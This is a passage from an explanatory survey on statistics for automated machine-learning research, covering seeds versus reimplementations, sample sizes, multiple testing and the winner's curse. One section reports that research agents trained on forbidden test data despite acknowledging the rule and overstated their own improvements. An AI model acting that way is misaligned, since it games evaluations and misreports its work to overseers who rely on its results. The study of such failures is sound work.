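A researcher who finds a high-scoring program can keep using it, or can have someone implement the idea again, perhaps for a larger model with a different codebase. To compare these options on each task, Ning and colleagues averaged the scores of the five programs for each idea, chose the idea with the best average and kept its best program. They then tested that program against the twelve fresh programs for the same idea.

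On the final data, the kept programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points in the Bounded process and 0.80 in the Agentic one. The fresh programs beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. The paper calls this difference the premium. It was 0.38 points for Bounded (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for Agentic (0.05 to 1.12). So about four-fifths of the Bounded gain and more than half of the Agentic gain disappeared when the model implemented the idea again.

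The overstatement is larger when measured from the scores that the researchers used to choose the programs. Those scores were higher than the final scores by another 0.24 points for Bounded and 0.68 for Agentic, partly because of the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to overstate true quality. As estimates of the idea's value, they were too high by 0.61 points for Bounded and 1.12 for Agentic.

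These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The median premium is only 0.03 points for Bounded and 0.02 for Agentic. Removing the most influential task lowers the average to 0.20 for Bounded and 0.14 for Agentic.

Crashes and timeouts also contribute, because the calculation counts a failed program as 10 per cent worse than the baseline. If the baseline's accuracy is 90 per cent, one failure among twelve fresh programs lowers their average by at least 0.75 points, more than either premium. Counting failures this way is reasonable for estimating what happens when somebody asks the same model to implement the idea again, since the new program may fail, but it is less informative about how much working programs differ.

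When Ning and colleagues counted only working programs that a model judged faithful, the premium was 0.29 points for Bounded (0.03 to 0.75) and 0.33 for Agentic (−0.05 to 1.00). One task supplied 97 per cent of the Agentic total, and without it the premium falls to 0.01. This suggests that rewriting an idea usually has little effect on its score, though it occasionally has a large one.

The premium was a secondary comparison, although the researchers had planned it before seeing the final results. In their four main tests, they examined whether trying several programs per idea helps in choosing a better idea. For each process, they compared a single program with the average of five, and the best of three with the average of three. They found no clear difference in any test, and the smallest p-value corrected for multiple tests was 0.56. The loss from choosing by one program instead of five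 was 0.00 points in the Bounded process (−0.42 to 0.34) and 0.14 in the Agentic process (−0.01 to 0.31). Both intervals extend to a loss of about a third of a point, so extra programs may still help.

Variation between programs can exaggerate the winner's gain, and so produce a premium, without changing which idea wins. In the second round, the best idea for a task beat the next best by an average of 1.4 points, a lead that is often large enough for it to win whichever program represents it. In the third round, one program and the average of five did equally well on 8 of the 18 tasks in the Bounded process and on 11 in the Agentic one.

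The setting is narrow. One family of models wrote the programs, the datasets were small, and the second and third rounds covered only four kinds of ideas. Gradient boosting in a mature library also leaves less room for mistakes than a new way of training a neural network. The figure of about one point should not be applied to language models, because seeds usually matter more there than they did here and nobody has run a comparable audit.

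### Dividing a budget between programs and seeds

Ning and colleagues give a formula for how precisely a set of experiments measures an idea. Let σ_M be the standard deviation between programs for the same idea, and σ_R the noise floor of a single program. If J independent programs each run with K seeds, the variance of their average score is

v = σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK).

More seeds reduce only the second term. A researcher who runs one program a thousand times learns that program's average score almost exactly, but the uncertainty about the idea is still at least σ_M.

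Suppose writing a program takes three times as much compute as running it once, and the budget is enough compute for 20 runs. Writing J programs and running each with K seeds then uses as much compute as J(3 + K) runs. The table shows four ways to divide the budget, with the standard deviation of the average for each in two cases. In the first case, which resembles the tabular tasks, scores vary more between programs than between seeds. The second case is the reverse.

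| Programs (J) | Seeds per program (K) | σ_M = 1.0, σ_R = 0.4 | σ_M = 0.2, σ_R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In the first case, five programs with one seed each are best, leaving half as much uncertainty as 17 runs of a single program. In the second case, two programs with seven seeds each are slightly better than one program with 17 seeds, and five programs with one seed each are the worst choice.

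The best number of seeds per program is

K* = (σ_R/σ_M) √(c_M/c_R),

where c_M is the cost of writing a program and c_R the cost of running it once. It gives 0.7 in the first case, which means one seed in practice, and 8.7 in the second. Ning and colleagues measured these costs in seconds. Writing and checking a program took 35 seconds in the Bounded process and 46 in the Agentic one, and a run took 14 and 12 seconds, so writing cost 2.6 and 3.7 times as much as running. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if writing had cost about 13 times as much for Bounded or 9.5 times as much for Agentic.

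When a run takes hours, writing the program takes little time by comparison, so it makes sense to write a new program for nearly every run. The exception is a change that leaves the programmer nothing to decide, such as a new value for one setting, because a second programmer would write the same program.

The formula assumes that the programs' errors are independent. If a model misreads a card the same way every time, all J programs share the mistake and averaging does not remove it. Ning and colleagues define an idea's quality as the average result of a particular process for writing programs, so a different model or a team of people could get a different average from the same card.

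### When researchers carried out the ideas

Each idea can be implemented many times when a program takes less than a minute to write. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied larger projects, in which human researchers implemented each idea once. The ideas were about language models, on topics such as factual accuracy, bias and coding. Human experts wrote some of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the AI ideas higher.

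Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. The random draw stopped researchers from picking the ideas that looked best. Researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

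The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas. Before the experiments, "effectiveness" was a prediction of how well the method would work. Afterwards, reviewers judged it from the results.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
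| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more harshly than a proposal, but this would affect both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. Careless work on the AI ideas is not an obvious explanation either, because reviewers rated the projects' faithfulness to the original idea at 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ideas, and gave both groups 3.58 out of 5 for code quality. The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, averaging 94 hours against 113, but they also said they knew their topics somewhat better.

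The study shows that the AI ideas lost their original lead after the experiments, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better. The human ideas scored higher on every rating after the experiments, though none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and the overall rating become significant if each review counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

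When each idea is implemented only once, its rating partly reflects how skilled or lucky its researcher was. Random assignment spreads these differences across both groups, and averaging over about twenty ideas in each group reduces their effect. This is why a set of noisy experiments could correct the reviewers' earlier judgement, even though one experiment might have got a given idea wrong. The ratings before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. Noise in both sets of ratings would weaken the correlation, but the result still gives little reason to think that reading a proposal can replace testing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the ideas of current models may hold up better.

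### When test data leaks into training

A well-written program can also get a high score because test questions or their answers have leaked into the training data. The model can then memorise them and score higher without improving on new questions. This leakage causes systematic false acceptance, which rerunning the program with new seeds does not correct. Reimplementing the idea in a new program helps only if that program doesn't share the leak.

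*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has the best published figures on how often research agents cause leaks. Agents were given a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and ten hours on one graphics processor to improve its score on a benchmark. They could find training data on the web but were not allowed to train on the test. A language model then audited each run's code and data, and any run in which it found a violation received the original base model's score.

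Agents generally acknowledged the rule in their notes, but some broke it. The audit of the newly added agents flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, with eight of the flags on a single programming benchmark that it ran only 12 times. An average over all tasks can therefore be low even when the rate on one task is very high. Some agents trained directly on the test questions, while others wrote close copies of them or used public datasets containing versions of them.

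Rank and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The flag counts are also uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the auditing model can miss a leak or flag an honest run, which is then falsely rejected.

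One leak shows why independent programs may not be enough. A benchmark's public dataset had a section labelled as training data that contained the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. The agent started afresh each time, but the misleading label was still there, so averaging over its programs would have left most of the false gain in place.

More recent agents also break rules. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 119 agent runs, some of them from PostTrainBench. It counts leakage and other violations, such as choosing a seed by its score. A run with k violations gets 1/(1 + k), so a clean run gets 1 and a run with one violation gets 0.5. On the PostTrainBench tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 over twelve runs, which corresponds to one violation in one run. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.83 over twelve runs, which means at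 least three of them contained a violation.

Shi and colleagues also compared the agents' claims with the results in their logs and found that only 16 to 29 per cent of the claimed improvements were real by that standard. A research system that relies on an agent's summary of its experiments therefore adds another source of false acceptance.

How much a leak of test questions raises the score depends partly on when it happens. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes a controlled experiment in which researchers added five copies of test questions from a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark early in an additional round of training. Scores jumped, but the gain shrank as the models trained on more text. When an agent trains on test questions at the end of its work, no further training follows to shrink the gain.

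The surest protection is to keep the test where neither the agent nor its programs can read it. Ning and colleagues did this by keeping the final answers inside the program that controlled the evaluation. This is harder with public benchmarks, since anyone can download the questions and copies turn up in other datasets.

Even a test protected against leakage can reward something other than the idea. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes leakage from training a model for the kind of task in the test. Such training breaks no rule, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

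*PostTrainBench* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The base models averaged 7.5 per cent, partly because they often gave answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they reached 18.1 per cent. The best agent's models reached 23.2 per cent, or 27.9 per cent in the paper's conference version. If an agent tests a new training method in this setting and the score rises from 7.5 to 18 per cent, the model may only have learned the answer format. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same practice with the format through ordinary training.

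## How many runs a comparison needs

When a new method scores better than its baseline, a significance test is a rule for deciding whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. The significance level, α, is the probability that the test reports a difference when the two methods are equally good, and researchers usually set it at 5 per cent. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size. Many researchers treat 80 per cent as the minimum, at which the test misses one in five real effects of that size. With more runs, a test can detect smaller effects at the same α.

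### The sample-size formula

Suppose each method runs n times with different seeds, and the noise floor is σ. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

s = σ√(2/n).

If the new method has no effect, the difference lies within 1.96s of zero 95 per cent of the time. The test therefore calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96s, or z_α/2 · s for a general significance level. If the new method has a true effect δ, the observed differences cluster around δ instead of zero. For 80 per cent of them to exceed the cutoff, δ must lie 0.84s above it, and the symbol for this second number is z_β. So

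δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) σ√(2/n),

and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/δ².

At 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, each method needs about 15.7 σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect to be detected. If σ is 0.008, close to what Kim and colleagues measured for the loss of their 300-million-parameter models, detecting an effect of 0.008 takes about 16 runs per method. An effect of 0.004 takes about 63, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. A machine that completes 288 five-minute runs in a day could therefore make nine comparisons for the larger effect or two for the smaller one.

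The formula assumes that σ is known. Researchers who estimate it from the same runs need slightly more, 17 and 64 runs, but the correction is large when there are few runs. With three runs per method, the formula gives 80 per cent power for an effect of 2.3σ, whereas a test that estimates σ needs an effect of about 3σ for the same power. The calculation also assumes that researchers fix the number of runs in advance and don't stop as soon as the result looks good.

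A system that tests many ideas against the same baseline can save some compute. If it runs the baseline 100 times, each new idea needs only 9 runs to detect an effect of one σ. The saving ends when the system accepts a change, because the baseline is then a different program.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the formula to calculate how many runs their Greek experiments would have needed. With a noise floor of 4.4 percentage points and 90% power, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Neither was feasible for them. These figures are uncertain because the noise floor is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the 6.3-point effect would need 3 runs per method at the low end and about 400 at the high end.

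One of their accuracy effects, that of a second phase of training, did survive. They could estimate it from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair. The difference was 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. Models trained for other purposes can thus serve as repetitions if they share the feature in question.

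### What one run of each method can show

Suppose a research loop runs each program once and keeps any change that scores better. It tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly lower the loss by one σ and 900 have no effect. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so a good idea scores better 76 per cent of the time. The loop accepts 76 of the 100 good ideas and about 450 of the 900 useless ones. Only 76 of the 526 accepted ideas, or 14 per cent, are real improvements.

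The size of the observed gain does not distinguish well between accepted ideas that are good and those that are useless. With σ = 0.008, the useless ones show an average gain of 0.009 and the good ones 0.013.

Let π be the share of tested ideas that truly help, P the probability that the verifier accepts such an idea, and F the probability that it accepts a useless one. The share of accepted ideas that are real is then

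πP / (πP + (1 − π)F).

John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, used an equivalent formula in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Before the test, the odds that an idea is real are π/(1 − π), and an acceptance multiplies them by P/F. With one run of each method, an acceptance multiplies them by only 0.76/0.5, or about 1.5.

The table gives the formula's results for other tests, again assuming that one idea in ten lowers the loss by one σ. A 5 per cent test accepts only 2.5 per cent of useless ideas, because the new method looks worse in half of its false alarms.

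| Runs per method | The loop accepts if the new method is | Real gains accepted | Useless ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | 76% | 50% | 14% |
| 16 | Better | 99.8% | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | Significantly better | 11% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 4 | Significantly better | 29% | 2.5% | 57% |
| 16 | Significantly better | 81% | 2.5% | 78% |

More runs barely help if the loop still accepts whatever has the better average, because a useless idea comes out ahead half the time no matter how many runs there are. A stricter cutoff removes most of the useless ideas, but with one run it also removes most of the good ones. With both a stricter cutoff and more runs, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an idea is good by about 32.

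A proof checker has a much larger ratio because F is almost zero. Suppose a checker rejects nine out of ten correct proofs and accepts one wrong proof in a million. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 100,000, so even if only one submission in ten is correct, 99.99 per cent of the accepted ones are. Rejecting most correct proofs therefore hardly affects how much one can trust an acceptance.

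The share also depends heavily on how many of the ideas help. If only one idea in a hundred helps, the 16-run test with a cutoff still produces three false acceptances for every correct one.

The assumption that bad ideas do nothing is optimistic. Suppose 10 per cent of ideas lower the loss by one σ, 45 per cent do nothing and 45 per cent raise it by one σ. If a loop runs each method once and accepts any change that lowers the measured loss, 26 per cent of the changes it accepts are harmful and only 19 per cent are helpful. On average, an accepted change makes the method slightly worse.

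Extra runs also make the test more likely to accept a useless idea that systematic error favours. If the error gives the idea an advantage of 0.004 and σ is 0.008, the 5 per cent test accepts it 29 per cent of the time with 16 runs per method and 80 per cent with 63.

### Why small studies exaggerate

In a study with low power, a small effect reaches significance only if luck makes it look bigger. Suppose a method lowers the loss by 0.004, the noise floor σ is 0.008, and a researcher trains three models with each method. Even if the researcher knows σ, the cutoff for significance is 0.0128, so any significant result is at least 3.2 times the true effect. The chance of a significant result is 9 per cent. Significant results average 0.016 in magnitude, four times the true effect, and about one in twenty makes the better method look worse. With 63 runs per method, significant results overstate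 the effect by only about 12 per cent.

A statistically significant result can still exaggerate an effect or get its direction wrong. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014) called these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language research, using an example in which 65 per cent of people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A survey of 100 people detects the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, and a survey of 25 detects it about 30 per cent of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 have to choose B for a significant result, so every significant survey of that size overstates the preference, putting it at 72 per cent or more. With 100 people, 61 are enough for significance, so a survey can be significant when it measures the true 65 per cent.

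These exaggerations can mislead a research system even when the idea works. If the first experiment shows a gain of 0.016 and a larger one shows 0.004, the system may conclude that the idea stopped working, when the first estimate was too high. Publishing only significant findings makes the problem worse because, as Card and colleagues point out, it distorts the literature as a whole.

### Pairing by seed

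A researcher can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing the scores seed by seed. If a certain data order is unlucky for both methods, subtracting one score from the other removes part of the bad luck. With a correlation ρ between the two methods' scores on the same seed, the variance of each difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ),

and the required number of runs shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves it. A correlation of zero saves nothing, and one would expect a low correlation if a small change to the program soon sends the two runs in different directions.

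In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested pairing on a new way to initialize some of a language model's weights. They trained models with 79 million and 318 million parameters, using three seeds for each method and size, and measured perplexity. They report that pairing cut the spread by about 30 per cent at both sizes.

Pairing probably reduced the variation by more than Cheng and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the standard deviation of the paired differences with that of the baseline's scores, but the difference between two independent runs varies more than a single run does. At the smaller size, the standard deviation would have been about 3.43 for unpaired differences and was 1.55 for paired ones, a reduction of 55 per cent. At the larger size, pairing reduced it from about 5.05 to 3.36, or by 33 per cent. These are all rough estimates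 because they come from only three seeds.

In this experiment, the seed's influence evidently lasted through training. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller baseline twice with seed 42 and got perplexities of 39.54 and 39.50, whereas scores with different seeds had a standard deviation of 2.25. This is only one repeat, and other programs may vary more when rerun with the same seed.

Even with pairing, three seeds could detect only large differences. Cheng and colleagues calculated that a difference in perplexity had to reach 3.85 at the smaller size and 8.34 at the larger one, about 9 and 28 per cent of the baseline. The new method raised perplexity by 1.65 at the smaller size and lowered it by 1.95 at the larger one, and neither change was significant. The limits of 3.85 and 8.34 are optimistic because they are the cutoffs for significance, and a true difference exactly that large would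 give a significant result only about 60 per cent of the time. For 80 per cent power, the true difference would have to be about 5.1 at the smaller size and 11.0 at the larger one.

The cutoffs are this high because three differences give only a rough estimate of how much differences vary. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares training recipes for a retrieval model. In one of its comparisons, the average difference over three seeds was 3.7 times its standard error. If the researchers had known the noise floor, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.0001. With the noise estimated from the same three seeds, it was 0.034.

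Researchers often report that a gain appeared with every seed, but with three seeds, a change with no effect produces three differences of the same sign one time in four. With all three seeds at the smaller size, Cheng and colleagues' new initial weights improved predictions that depended on distant text. At the larger size, they improved these predictions with two seeds and worsened them with the third. The effect may depend on size, but with only three seeds per size, the different results could also reasonably be due to chance.

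### The record rule in the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Each record builds on the previous one, as each champion does in an automated search. The contest began among human programmers, but METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that the contest's leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents as of April.

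In early 2025, *modded nanogpt*, the contest's project page, required entrants to submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss was at most 3.28. A single run below 3.28 was not enough, because it could be due to chance. Under this rule, a program whose true average is exactly 3.28 has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and a worse program has a smaller chance.

Comparing a program with a fixed target takes fewer runs than comparing it with another program, because the target has no noise. The 2 in the sample-size formula disappears, and δ becomes the margin below the target. If the noise floor is 0.0014, a program that averages 0.0014 below the target needs about 10 runs for an 80 per cent chance of passing at the 1 per cent level. A program with half that margin needs about 40.

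*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record attempt from May 2026 in which three students at Yale tried a couple of dozen groups of changes. They ran each idea once and dropped about a third of the ideas at that point because the harm was obvious. One change raised the loss by 0.04, almost 30 times the noise floor, so they could reject it without a second run. The remaining ideas typically got eight runs.

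The students considered effects smaller than about one noise floor undetectable with eight runs per method. Even an effect of exactly one noise floor would be significant only about half the time with that many runs, so the students may have discarded some small but real gains.

The idea that worked was a small adjustment to the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different words. It lowered the loss enough for the students to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. They ran each version ten times on their own machine:

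| Version | Steps | Time in seconds | Average loss | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

djdumpling gives p ≈ 0.0014 for the new method's improvement in loss over the old record. The published averages don't support this. The difference is 0.00076, only 1.3 times its standard error, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.2. A test of whether the new method's loss is below 3.28 does give 0.0014, so the number probably comes from that test. This is the test that the contest's rule requires, and the new method passes it easily.

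The best evidence that the adjustment helps is the comparison with the old record program, shortened to train for the same number of steps as the new one. The new method's loss is 0.0045 lower, about ten times the standard error. Without that control, a reader would know that the new program was faster and still reached the target, but not whether the adjustment contributed.

Another track of the speedrun fixes the model and the data and lets entrants change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and related settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on this track in 2026, writes that results have to clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking" (picking seeds that happen to score well).

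OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest held in March and April 2026 for models that fit into 16 megabytes, required each new record to improve on the current best by at least 0.005 in loss, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. If its runs vary about as much as the speedrun's, a useless change would appear to improve the loss that much in less than 1 per cent of single comparisons. The rule also excludes real gains smaller than 0.005, even if an entrant proves them with hundreds of runs.

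### How many runs researchers use

Card and colleagues found in 2020 that much language-processing research had too little statistical power. They looked at claimed improvements on GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tests, and estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that could be detected on each test with 80 per cent power. On SST-2, where models judge whether a film review is positive, the smallest detectable gain was 1.02 percentage points, but the average claimed gain was 0.57. On MRPC, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same, it was 1.62 points, against an average claim of 0.63. On QNLI, a larger test about questions and answers, it was 0.55 points, and the average claim was 1.31. Overall, the researchers estimated that only 46 per cent of the comparisons had adequate power.

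Studies with human judges also tended to be too small. The most common design at a major conference in 2019 had three people rate each of 100 texts. One estimate is that this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale when ratings varied as much as they did in most of the data examined.

These calculations concern the number of test questions or ratings, with one trained model per method. They leave out variation between training runs, so the real power to compare two training methods was even lower.

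There seems to be no recent systematic count of how many seeds machine learning papers use. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which trains models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, says that comparisons at this scale rarely repeat runs with independent seeds. It uses three seeds for nearly all its main comparisons, although one setting has only two usable runs because the third diverged. It used a single seed to choose most learning rates. Most of the automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined don't publish their seeds, so outsiders often can't tell how many were used.

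## Choosing the best result from many experiments

A test that works well for one idea becomes unreliable when a system applies it to hundreds of ideas and keeps the successes. Some useless ideas pass by luck, and the best score overstates the quality of the idea behind it. If every candidate uses the same validation set, the search can also overfit to that set, and rerunning the experiments with new seeds does not correct this.

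### Testing many ideas

Suppose a system tests 100 useless ideas at a significance level of 5 per cent, with a test that looks only for improvements. On average, five of them pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false acceptance across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction limits it by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, an idea passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, which keeps the family-wise error rate below 5 per cent whether or not the tests are independent. To keep 80 per cent power for an effect of one noise floor, each method then needs about 34 runs, compared with 12 for a single test. With 1,000 tests it needs about 45, so the number of runs per idea grows much more slowly than the number of tests.

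A research system can usually tolerate a few false acceptances if most of the ideas it accepts are useful. The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, where R is the number of ideas the system accepts and V is the number of those that are useless. V/R counts as zero when the system accepts nothing.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to control the false discovery rate in 1995. Their method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of kα/m. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below that limit, then accepts that idea and every idea with a smaller p-value. The table shows the six smallest p-values from a made-up set of ten tests, with α at 5 per cent. The other four are above 0.2.

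| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six ideas pass. Two pass under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. With the latter, the third idea passes even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. If ten ideas were all useless, an average of only 0.19 of them would have p-values of 0.019 or less. Here four do, so about 5 per cent of those four would be expected to be false positives.

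The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and also when every candidate is compared with the same baseline runs. But a shared baseline makes false acceptances cluster. If the baseline runs had unlucky seeds, many useless ideas pass at once, and the next batch may have no false acceptances.

### The winner's curse

Even when a system picks the right candidate, the winning score usually overstates that candidate's quality. Ning and colleagues give the standard formula. If J candidates are equally good and their scores vary with standard deviation s, the best score exceeds their true quality by s·c_J on average, where c_J is the expected maximum of J draws from a standard normal distribution. c_J is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With a noise floor of s = 0.008, the best of 100 equally good programs will appear to lower the loss by 0.020 on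 average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. They showed that it occurs even if each estimate is right on average and the options differ in quality. Suppose higher is better. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. A's true value is at most B's, and A's estimate is at least B's, so

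true value of A − estimate of A ≤ true value of B − estimate of B.

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so on average the chosen option is no better than its estimate.

The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average of all candidates. Suppose the true gains of a system's ideas follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each measured gain x has noise of standard deviation s. The best estimate of the true gain is then

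μ + (x − μ) · τ²/(τ² + s²).

If noise is small compared with the real differences between ideas, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the measured gain. If noise is much larger than those differences, the estimate is only a small part of the measured gain.

The same model gives a way to divide a fixed budget of runs. Suppose the average idea has no effect, τ is 0.004, a single run has noise of 0.008, and the system can do 100 runs. Suppose also that the baseline is known precisely and that producing ideas uses none of the budget.

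| Ideas | Runs per idea | Measured gain of the best | Its expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0156 | 0.0052 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.0111 | 0.0056 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0073 | 0.0052 |

Trying 100 ideas once each produces the highest score but the smallest real gain, only a fifth of the gain the system measured. Testing 25 ideas four times each finds a better idea, though its measured score is lower.

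Shrinkage requires an estimate of τ. A researcher who has measured the noise floor can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of all the measured gains. In the example with one run per idea, the total variance is 80 millionths and noise accounts for 64, which leaves 16 for τ². This estimate is rough, because with 100 ideas the total is uncertain by about 11 millionths. The true gains may also not follow a bell curve. If most ideas do nothing and one in a hundred is a breakthrough, the formula will shrink the breakthrough's measured gain far too much.

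A simpler correction is to rerun the winner with new seeds and report only the new scores. This removes the luck of the original seeds but not the luck of the validation set, which can inflate the gain by several points when the set is tiny. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested MIPROv2, a program that searches for better prompts, on a task in which a language model sorts questions by type. With 16 validation questions, the gain that MIPROv2 reported exceeded the gain on held-out questions by 5.5 points. With a larger validation set, the excess was only 0.7 points, and the held-out gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. In some runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

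Agents also plan further work around lucky results. In a speedrun task that Shi and colleagues analyzed, 60 per cent of follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on an improvement that was not real.

### Reusing one validation set

The standard account of the winner's curse covers candidates that were fixed before anyone saw a score. A research agent uses each score to design the next candidate, which can produce a much larger error.

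If 1,000 classifiers answer 10,000 yes-or-no validation questions at random, the best of them will get about 51.6 per cent right, which is a mild winner's curse. The effect is larger if someone reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The classifiers now average about 50.4 per cent on the validation questions, and the majority vote is right on about 60 per cent. On new questions, the vote would still get 50 per cent. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in 2015.

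In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout. The researcher can use the training data freely, but only a separate program can read the holdout data. For each candidate, the program computes the score on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold. With a threshold of 2 points, the program returns 84.1 for a candidate that scores 84.1 per cent on the training data and 83.6 on the holdout, and roughly 84 for one that scores 95 and 84.

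A search can therefore query the holdout a very large number of times, as long as few candidates overfit. This makes the method better suited to language models that read each text only once, because their training loss is close to their validation loss. An image classifier may get nearly every training example right and many new ones wrong, so almost every query would use up some of the budget.

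Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. It shows a candidate's rounded score only if the candidate beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one point, the Ladder would show new scores for very few of the 1,000 random classifiers, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that returns one bit, "improved" or "not improved". Their guarantee comes from counting how many different messages the agent could have received. Suppose it may submit at most T models. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement there are at most

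N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one model, so there are only N_j models whose validation scores could mislead. With n validation examples, the accuracy of the j-th improved model on the validation set differs from its true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n),

except with probability δ_j. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper calculation brought the limits in their experiments down to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

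Even those limits are too wide to confirm a half-point gain. They also apply only to the trained model, whose lead may come from a lucky seed rather than the method.

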